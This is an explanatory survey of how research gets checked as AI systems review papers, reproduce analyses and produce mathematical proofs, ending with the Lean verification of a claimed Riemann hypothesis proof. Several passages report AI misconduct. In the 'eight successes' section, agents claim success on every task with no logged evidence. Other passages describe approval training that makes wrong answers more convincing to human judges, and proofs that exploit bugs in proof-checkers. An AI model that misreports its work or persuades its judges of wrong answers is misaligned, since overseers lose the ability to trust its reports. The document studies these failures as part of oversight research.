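A different design could have used the two committees to estimate how many flawed papers both had missed. Suppose each committee finds 20 flawed papers, and ten papers are on both lists. Each committee has found half of the papers the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of all flawed papers. The total would then be about 40, of which the committees together found 30 and missed ten. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see. Neither NeurIPS experiment kept the list of errors required for this calculation.

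### AI systems as reviewers and error-finders

ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, ran a randomized trial of AI feedback for its 2025 reviewers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system from five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that read a paper and a reviewer's report on it, then privately suggested improvements to the report. The system took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per report. Reviewers later changed 26.6% of the 18,946 reports that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reports in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reports clearer and more informative.

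This trial tested how well reviewers write rather than their ability to detect errors. The system looked for vague criticism, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered in reviews. Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to raise new objections, so it would not have pointed out a broken proof that a reviewer had missed.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for errors in published papers. One copy of the model read a paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, and a second copy removed the false alarms. They ran this checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and a machine learning journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of the papers. At NeurIPS, the average number flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

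To measure precision, the share of the checker's flags that are real errors, the researchers went through 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They judged 86 of the confirmed errors serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader, and the checker had marked 62 of those as serious. The researchers had also built the checker, so an independent team might have been stricter in confirming its flags. To measure recall, the share of real errors that the checker flags, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60%.

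These figures look much better than the 30% for medical reviewers, but the errors were of a different kind. Recognizing a badly designed trial takes judgement about what should have been done, whereas a misprinted formula is visible on the page. People would also still have to sort the real errors from the false flags. At the same rate, the checker would raise about 91,000 flags on the 19,619 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, and about 15,000 of them would be false.

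Models have done worse on natural errors than on planted ones. In May 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested several models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only 6% of its flags matched a known error. Some of the other flags may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 21% is out of date, but a 60% recall on planted errors may still overstate the rate for a typical paper.

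Errors planted to test checkers can themselves be invalid. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a benchmark in which AI models insert errors into papers and other models try to find them. It reports a manual inspection of a sample of 20 altered papers. In one of them, the models had failed to produce a valid error. A checker that correctly found nothing wrong with that passage could have been marked down.

AI reviewers also tend to give generous ratings. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) identifies inflated ratings as a particular risk when a model drafts the whole review. AI reviewers seem to be most generous to text written by AI. In 2025 Rui Li and colleagues simulated a conference in which AI agents wrote and reviewed papers, and found that the AI reviewers gave AI-written papers markedly higher scores than human-written ones. They attributed this partly to a preference for language models' writing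 style. Also in 2025, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI agent write papers with fabricated results. AI reviewers often gave these papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes while raising doubts about their integrity in the same review.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to June 2026 and still found that AI reviews can be coherent but lenient, and that leading models miss hidden errors. An author can also use an AI reviewer's scores to revise a paper until it passes. The final score then partly measures how well the paper suits that reviewer, so it is weaker evidence than the same score from a reviewer the author never consulted.

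### Having AI systems rerun the analysis

An AI system with access to the data and code can test a paper's numbers directly. In an experiment that Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported in 2025, 288 researchers worked in 103 teams to reproduce published social science. Some teams used no AI, some used it as an assistant, and some only guided an AI system that did the work. According to Kubota and colleagues, the AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding errors in code and data, especially where the code ran properly but handled the data in a way that made no sense. The human-only teams also found more major errors than the teams with an AI assistant. The AI systems in this experiment were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging whether people or AI systems would do better today.

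Kubota and colleagues' own system works without a human team. It reads a paper and the description of its dataset, writes code for the analysis, runs the code and compares the output with the published table. If an AI scores the match below 95 out of 100, the system revises the code and tries again. They demonstrated the system on one sociology paper.

Searching for a match to the published numbers can reveal steps the original paper left out, but it is a risky test of whether the paper is right. If the published table contains a mistake, the system may keep changing how it treats missing values or which variables it uses until it reproduces the mistake. It would be safer to settle on the analysis before the system sees the published numbers, and to report the first result along with the closest match.

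Benchmarks for reproducing published results have gone out of date quickly. CORE-Bench, released in 2024, gives an agent the code and data from published papers and asks it to get the code running and answer questions about the output. The best agent initially scored 21% on the hardest version. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%. That score includes manual corrections to the automatic grading, which had given the model 78%.

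PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is harder because the agent has to write all the code for a machine learning paper itself. The best model tested at the time earned 21% of the available credit on 20 papers. On a subset of three papers, doctoral students and graduates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours. Those scores are too old to indicate what current agents can do. Both benchmarks use the published paper as the standard, so even a perfect score on either would show that an agent can repeat an analysis, not that it would notice an error in it.

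### An agent that reported eight successes

A checker may need to confirm that an AI system did the work at all before judging whether the result is right. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small tasks, such as setting up software and training an image model. In the first condition, the prompts told the agents to reflect on and criticize their own work, but nothing checked their reports. The agents reported success on all eight tasks, but when Chen checked the experiment log, no task had a finished run with the files it should have produced.

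That does not prove that the agents did nothing, because logging was optional in this condition, unlike in the others, and an agent could have completed a task without recording it. Chen also ran each condition only once, and argues that this is enough because a record either exists or doesn't. But an agent could leave a record in one run and not in another.

In the second condition, software searched the log after each task and blocked any claim without evidence. Five or six of the eight tasks passed (the paper gives both figures). In the third condition, software also checked each plan in advance for missing or placeholder entries, and seven tasks passed. Chen counts two failures in the second condition as false claims, but the software had caught both. The advance check therefore seems to have prevented wasted runs more than false reports. Together, the two checks added about 8% to the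 running time.

Checking the log is an easy way to catch an agent that reports work it can't document. It would not catch data leakage, because the log would look normal. Outsiders often can't make even this check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had published code but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

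### People judging systems that know more than they do

In the experiments that most closely resemble supervising a more capable researcher, people judge answers they could not easily have worked out themselves. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can measure how often the judges are fooled.

People who check a model's work without help can become easier to fool when the model is trained on human approval. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's work before and after such training. The people had a few minutes to check each answer to a question about a long text or each computer program. The training made the model's wrong answers more convincing without making it better at the tasks. People became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer about a text and 18 points more likely to accept a faulty program. This fits the warning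 by Bowkis and colleagues about training on human approval.

An AI critic can help people find errors. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code written by ChatGPT, partly by having people insert bugs into the code and describe them. In tests published in 2024, the model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and found about as many real bugs. This is one of the few experiments in this section to test a checker on both planted and naturally occurring errors.

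Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate by asking judges questions about a story they were not allowed to read. In each debate, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from only one advocate, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

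Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters for the same kind of question in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% with no help, where guessing would have given 50%. The judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. In Wen's experiment, which seems to show the opposite, nobody argued against the persuasive model. A skilled opponent can quote the passage that a misleading argument leaves out.

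Not every form of debate has worked. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people a single argument for each answer, without letting the advocates respond to each other, and the arguments did not help. The story experiments also tested debate under favourable conditions, because the judges lacked information rather than ability, and a short quotation could supply the missing information. A person who can't follow a proof in algebraic geometry will not be able to do so just because somebody quotes the crucial line.

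Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this difference with weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the judge could not see the text. On mathematics, programming and other tasks where the judge saw everything but was less capable than the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. These tasks are closer to the situation of a safety researcher who has all of an AI system's code and logs but doesn't understand why its method works.

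## AI-written proofs and papers against the capacity to review them

In most of those experiments, the experimenters knew the right answers. In 2026, companies began publishing hundreds of AI-written proofs of open problems, and mathematicians had to judge them without known answers to check them against.

### First Proof and the Erdős problems

First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, is an intermediate case. Each problem comes from a mathematician who has already solved it, so a human solution exists for comparison. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first batch in February 2026. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary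 and other people's analysis.

For the second batch, experts graded the solutions from four publicly available AI systems on both correctness and exposition. According to Tao, a solution passed if the referee found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, and each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

Between them the systems passed on seven of the ten problems, but with so small a sample, the true rate on problems of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. That rate is also for the best of four attempts, so someone who receives a single, ungraded AI-written proof can expect worse. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for a project that graded their products, and that some of the money went into research grants for the referees. Weinreich offers no evidence that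 this changed any grade, but journal editors would want referees to declare such an interest.

Reviewers have no answer key for the problems in the Erdős database, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs. Storyboard18 reported in January 2026 that several problems in the database had moved from "open" to "solved" within weeks, many of them credited to AI systems. In some cases, the AI had found a solution published long ago. "Open" in the database means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had located existing papers. Reviewers therefore have to establish whether a proof is new as well as whether it is correct.

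The AI-written proofs that nobody will vouch for have probably accumulated because people have little to gain by vouching for them. Many Erdős problems are minor, so a person who spends a week checking one of these proofs gets little credit if it is right and some embarrassment if they miss an error. Weinreich says journal editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent human-written papers, and predicts that few mathematicians will agree to referee AI-written ones.

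### The release of 6 October

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results that its AI had found using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of every result. On 21 September the company said that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once.

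OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed progress on 372, and the manuscripts are grouped by problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent.

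OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. Ten hours of a referee's time, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's team paid its human researchers, would cost $1,500. Reading one of these results may therefore cost more than producing it did. (OpenAI's average may leave out the problems on which the model failed. If it does, and each failure cost as much as a success, the true cost per result is about eleven times higher.)

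OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which AI companies often leave out. This let Leech and colleagues compare the 9% of problems on which the company now claimed progress with the 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. But OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The most celebrated paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal ½. The paper proves, in 199 pages, that none of them exceeds 7/8. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that a human author would have won an instant Fields Medal for it. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function,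 so there is little room for a mistranslation, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The result was out of date in just over six weeks, because the Riemann hypothesis, proved on 20 November, implies it. A reader who had put the paper aside in October would have lost little, except perhaps the method. Some backlogs may shrink in this way, as new results supersede papers that nobody has reviewed.

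### What readers found in it

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a single sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

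Other papers in the release depend on each other in the same way. One claims to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, which would settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The 62-page paper relies on two other new papers from the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have only about an 86% chance of holding. Mathematicians often build on unpublished work, but that work usually comes from someone else and has had some readers. In a release like this, experts can save effort by first checking the papers that the largest number of others depend on.

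Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, about 42%, had Lean proofs of their main results, which leaves 419 without a machine check. OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". In August every result had come with a Lean proof, so the share with a machine check fell by more than half in two months, even though formalization had become much cheaper.

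Reading the other 419 manuscripts would take about 4,200 hours at ten hours each, so 84 referees, a tiny fraction of the world's mathematicians, could finish in a year if each spared 50 hours. But ten hours is an average for ordinary papers, and nobody can check a 62-page proof that settles a famous problem in that time. For many of the manuscripts, only a handful of people have the right expertise, and the same few may be the obvious referees for several, on top of their existing work. These limits help explain why more than three dozen mathematicians used words such as "overwhelming" and "unprecedented".

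Nobody seems to have published a full count of how many manuscripts experts had read by December. The 17 withdrawals and repairs amount to 2.4% of the release, but they reflect only errors found and reported in the first four days. This figure doesn't distinguish manuscripts that an expert has read and found correct from those that no one has opened. In November, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) still gave the total as 719. That is weak evidence that few serious errors had come to light since, because the total may have come from an early count.

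The 300 formalized results also need a human check, although a much quicker one. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Eigner and colleagues propose finalizing the list of claims before any software runs, so that an AI system can't replace a hard claim with an easier one without anyone noticing. If a claim is ambiguous, the software tests each reading separately. In a small demonstration, one reading of a claim was true and another was false. Eigner and colleagues add that agreement between two AI systems doesn't show that either interpreted the claim correctly.

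### Tao's five stages

Tao predicted this sort of trouble in August, seven weeks before the release. He asks what would go wrong if mathematicians tried as hard as they could to solve as many open problems as possible. They would produce many wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody can explain, so it needs a clear exposition. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept the result, which at present happens largely through refereeing and publication. Finally, the most important results have to enter the textbooks. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization, which means stating the theorem in its natural generality, replacing its first proof with the right one and connecting it to related theorems.

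| Stage | Backlog that Tao predicts | Signs of it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a proof | None | 372 results in one release |
| Verifying it | Proofs that nobody has verified | 419 manuscripts with no Lean proof; unvouched Erdős proofs |
| Writing it up clearly | Verified proofs with no readable account | OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw data |
| Acceptance by other mathematicians | More good papers than volunteers can referee | Editors who cannot find one referee |
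| Canonicalization | More published results than textbooks can absorb | Too early to tell |

Speeding up one stage of mathematical work shifts the backlog to the next. If AI systems had formalized all 719 manuscripts by Christmas, mathematicians would have 719 verified results to understand instead of 419 manuscripts to verify. Tao expects AI to help greatly with verification and somewhat with exposition, but very little with canonicalization, which depends on a broad consensus that forms slowly. He also considers canonicalization the most valuable stage, partly because AI systems learned their mathematics from the results of that stage.

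He warns that AI can also polish an exposition too much. When a person writes a paper, the difficult parts usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. AI-written papers tend to explain trivialities at length and the new idea only briefly. This is a particular problem for referees, who have to decide what to read closely.

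The October release confirms the first backlog but provides less evidence about the later ones. Tao's argument also depends on the assumption that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks, which has become hard to dispute since August. He notes that referees were under strain long before AI.

### A shortage of checking or of understanding?

Mathematicians could easily check an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but they could not see where it came from. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map from complex n-dimensional space to itself can be inverted near every point, it can be inverted on the whole space. In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension. Checking it requires calculating one determinant, confirming that it is a nonzero constant, and finding two different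 points that the map sends to the same place. Weinreich agrees that this is easy to do by hand. Tao posted an explanation of the example and disclosed that he was reporting ideas he had obtained from AI.

There was no shortage of checking. Within a week, tens of follow-up papers had appeared, many written with AI, so others could evidently use the counterexample before anyone had explained it well.

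With the unformalized October papers, the shortage arises at an earlier stage. Readers don't know whether the proofs are right, and few will make the effort to understand a proof that may fail because of a sign error. Machine checking would help with this and could make people more willing to learn from the proofs, but it would not help with the Jacobian counterexample.

Zong and Zhang treat whether a result is worth anyone's attention as a third, separate question. A paper can be correct but unimportant, and a single overall score hides this. They suggest a formula for deciding what scarce experts should check first, which multiplies scores for the claim and the checker, then divides by the effort the check requires. Nobody has measured most of these factors, and multiplying guesses can produce a ranking that looks more precise than it is. Still, under this formula experts would check the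 two papers behind the Hilbert result well before most Erdős proofs that nobody has vouched for, which seems right.

Tao and Weinreich disagree about whether people can acquire understanding by digesting proofs they did not write. Tao wants mathematicians to shift some of the prestige from whoever proves a theorem first to those who verify and explain it. Weinreich thinks writing a proof is an irreplaceable part of understanding it, and an author always understands a paper better than its referee. He compares a mathematician who passes on AI-written explanations of AI-written proofs to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both without learning any chess.

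The analogy fits someone who only forwards text. It is less fair to a reader who questions the explanation, works through examples and finds mistakes. The people who wrote out Perelman's proof did this, and they understood the proof well enough to correct it, though they had not discovered it.

### Submissions, invented references and new rules

NeurIPS received more than twice as many main-track submissions in 2025 as in 2020, a growth rate of about 18% a year. Much of this growth came before AI systems could write a credible paper, so AI can't be the main cause of the whole increase. ICLR has grown faster recently, from about 11,600 submissions for the 2025 conference to 19,619 for 2026. Machine learning has also attracted many new researchers and a great deal of money, and submission counts alone can't separate these causes.

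More authors also means more potential reviewers. If every NeurIPS paper in 2025 had four reviews, the conference's 20,000 or so reviewers had to write a little over four each, which is manageable. The problem is quality, because a conference that doubles its reviewers in a few years has to recruit people with less experience. Some reviewers also leave the work to AI. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI wrote about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. If so, part of the apparent growth in reviewing capacity comes from AI reviews submitted under a person's name, and experiments have found that AI reviewers are lenient and miss errors.

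Invented references that get through peer review are a rough measure of how closely reviewers read. GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them. The organizers replied, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. But looking up a reference takes only a minute or two, and in these papers either no reviewer did so or nobody acted on the result. The 1% rate is weak evidence of how many papers contain errors that are harder to find.

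arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has responded by asking for more evidence that somebody trusts the author or the work. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them. In early 2026 arXiv stopped treating a university email address as sufficient for first-time authors, who now generally need an endorsement from an established author in the field. These rules reduce the number of submissions moderators must review, but they don't test whether a paper is correct. They also make it harder for an outsider to post a good result, and established authors can still post as many AI-written papers as before. Neither rule affected the October release, because OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository.

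STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose rules that test the authors. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each person may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. The five-paper limit did not keep the total down, although it may have prevented a larger one.

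The video comes close to Tao's suggested rule of thumb that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. An author could still read out a script written by AI, like Weinreich's novice copying moves. Live questions, as in a seminar, would be a better test, but they would take up the time of the experts the rules are supposed to spare. The public list may discourage careless submissions while taking less of that time, because colleagues can see who submitted a paper that turns out to be wrong.

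### What mathematicians have asked for

The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, came out of a workshop the year before. Its 23 recommendations are for mathematicians, their organizations and funders, and policymakers. It recommends that individuals disclose the software they used, try to credit the sources of an idea and, where feasible, supply formal proofs to help reviewers. It also recommends that credit and responsibility stay with people. These measures depend on authors cooperating, and those who submit papers they can't follow are unlikely to be the most careful about disclosure.

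In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement dated 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Weinreich reports that 8,000 people had endorsed the statement by late September. He goes further, calling for total opposition to AI in mathematics. He would like journals to certify human understanding, and anyone who could demonstrate full command of a paper would become its co-owner, even after publication. He acknowledges that this would take an immense amount of time, since explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course.

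Nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) on 21 September, with OpenAI's help, to turn such concerns into guidelines. Eight days later, the group asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It feared a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI followed some of this advice in October, when it gave average computing costs, kept every earlier version of a paper public and promised to pay for workshops on AI-produced results. It refused to stop testing because, it said, evaluating internal models helps it develop tools for science sooner (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026).

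AGMAI's concern about access partly conflicts with the concern about backlogs. If OpenAI released the model, mathematicians could question it about its proofs, which might help them understand the results. But thousands of other people could also use it to write papers. A pause in testing would slow new results without helping anyone read the existing ones.

By 26 October OpenAI had changed its approach. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and announced that it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to make sense of new results. OpenAI handled each of the three results differently. It published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction, and left mathematicians to organize themselves.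 It arranged for an external group to interpret the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. It withheld a result in particle physics until outside experts had decided how to release it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), relaying interviews by The Verge, reports that researchers found the results important but were tired of the stream of announcements. Many wanted the whole field to share the checking and asked why OpenAI was choosing the experts itself. The objection is strongest for the physics result, because nobody outside the chosen group could check it for errors. The Kakeya proof was public and had a Lean version, but the mathematician Brendan Hassett, who thought it looked well founded, said he had not checked the Lean proof either.

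## The Riemann hypothesis proof and what a machine check establishes

OpenAI's Kakeya proof came with a paper as well as a Lean version. Less than four weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct, although nobody had read all of it or could explain it from beginning to end.

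### A proof without a paper

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he looked for a similar setting in which they might prove the hypothesis. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work lasted from 6 October to 16 November. The same method proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how the primes are spread over sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ....

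The code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He said he had left out a prose version because it was far too long to read, and many news reports repeated the page count he gave. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the page count a joke and guessed that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary.

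### Buzzard's four questions

On Xena, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers them one by one.

**Is the formal statement the right one?** Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even integers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The definition also excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

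The amount a person has to read depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, which is still open, takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems from October that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but the reported figure of 300 manuscripts with formal proofs of their main results is probably too high.

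**Does the code compile?** Lean has to process every file without an error, which can require a very large computer. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He used a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof compiled without errors on the day of release. Dozens of other people got the same result.

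Code that compiles could still prove something trivial under a famous name by redefining a familiar term. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a short "challenge" file that states the theorem, leaves the proof blank and imports only Mathlib. A tool called Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. Comparator also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, according to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. Comparator and a second, independent tool both confirmed that the code proves the statement in the challenge file.

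Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these are that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that equivalent objects can be treated as one object, and that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definitions.

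**Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?** To make this unlikely, people ran several programs that different programmers had written. Sutherland had these results by 22:05 UTC on the day of release:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, one file at a time | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda, written in the programming language Rust | accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
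| con-leche, which has a proof of its own correctness | accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after he raised a time limit |

Nanoda and con-leche read an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that lists the reasoning and contains no code to run. A malicious program hidden in the original files therefore could not have interfered with either checker.

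Maier notes that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which made some people suspicious of the timing. The timing didn't matter for judging whether the proof was correct, because outsiders could run every check without relying on the company.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted *grh-lean*, a much shorter proof of the same five theorems (the Riemann hypothesis and four statements of the generalized version). The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A second edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition passed every check a day later. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The statements had not changed, so nobody had to vet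 them again.

The 17 million lines were therefore a poor guide to how much argument the theorem needs. The compact edition is shorter than the 120,000-line formalization of the packing result in 24 dimensions, which started from a 17-page paper. Line counts depend partly on layout, so small differences mean little. An AI system that succeeds as soon as Lean accepts its proof gains nothing by removing repetition or detours. Shortening a Lean proof is fairly safe, though, because the kernel will reject any cut that breaks the argument, whereas a human editor shortening a written proof could miss the error.

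A shorter proof isn't always clearer. The edition for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need some material that a proof-checking kernel doesn't.

### What people still have to trust

Anyone who accepts the result still relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. One way to test a definition is to derive consequences that don't mention it. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but can be understood without complex analysis. It states that for every n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × log log n, where γ is about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, the two formalizations probably could not have been combined.

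Trust in the kernels is a larger concern, because bugs were found in them in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition and from which any theorem follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so people who used Comparator were safe.

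On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel skipped a check on a complicated kind of data type. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False three days later, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

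Nanoda did not share this bug, but it had a different one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar exploited both in a single proof. Suppose two checkers each have a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof by accident. If their faults are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. But somebody who is searching for faults can write one proof that exploits a fault in each checker, so this calculation no longer applies. Running more checkers gives much better protection against accidents than against deliberate attacks.

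Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. He still thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one bug in Lean's kernel. But the theory behind it was still unfinished in the summer of 2026.

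Breitner began on 30 July by asking Claude for a less ambitious checker that would justify each of its steps separately in set theory. Every Lean expression would stand for a set, and whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, it would prove that both stood for the same set. This checker handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The work also produced a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types, including the kind behind the Collatz bug, from five basic ones. Breitner later created con-leche, which has a single correctness proof that covers every input in advance. The version of con-leche supplied with Lean did not support one data type in Alpöge's proof, so Sutherland used a newer version.

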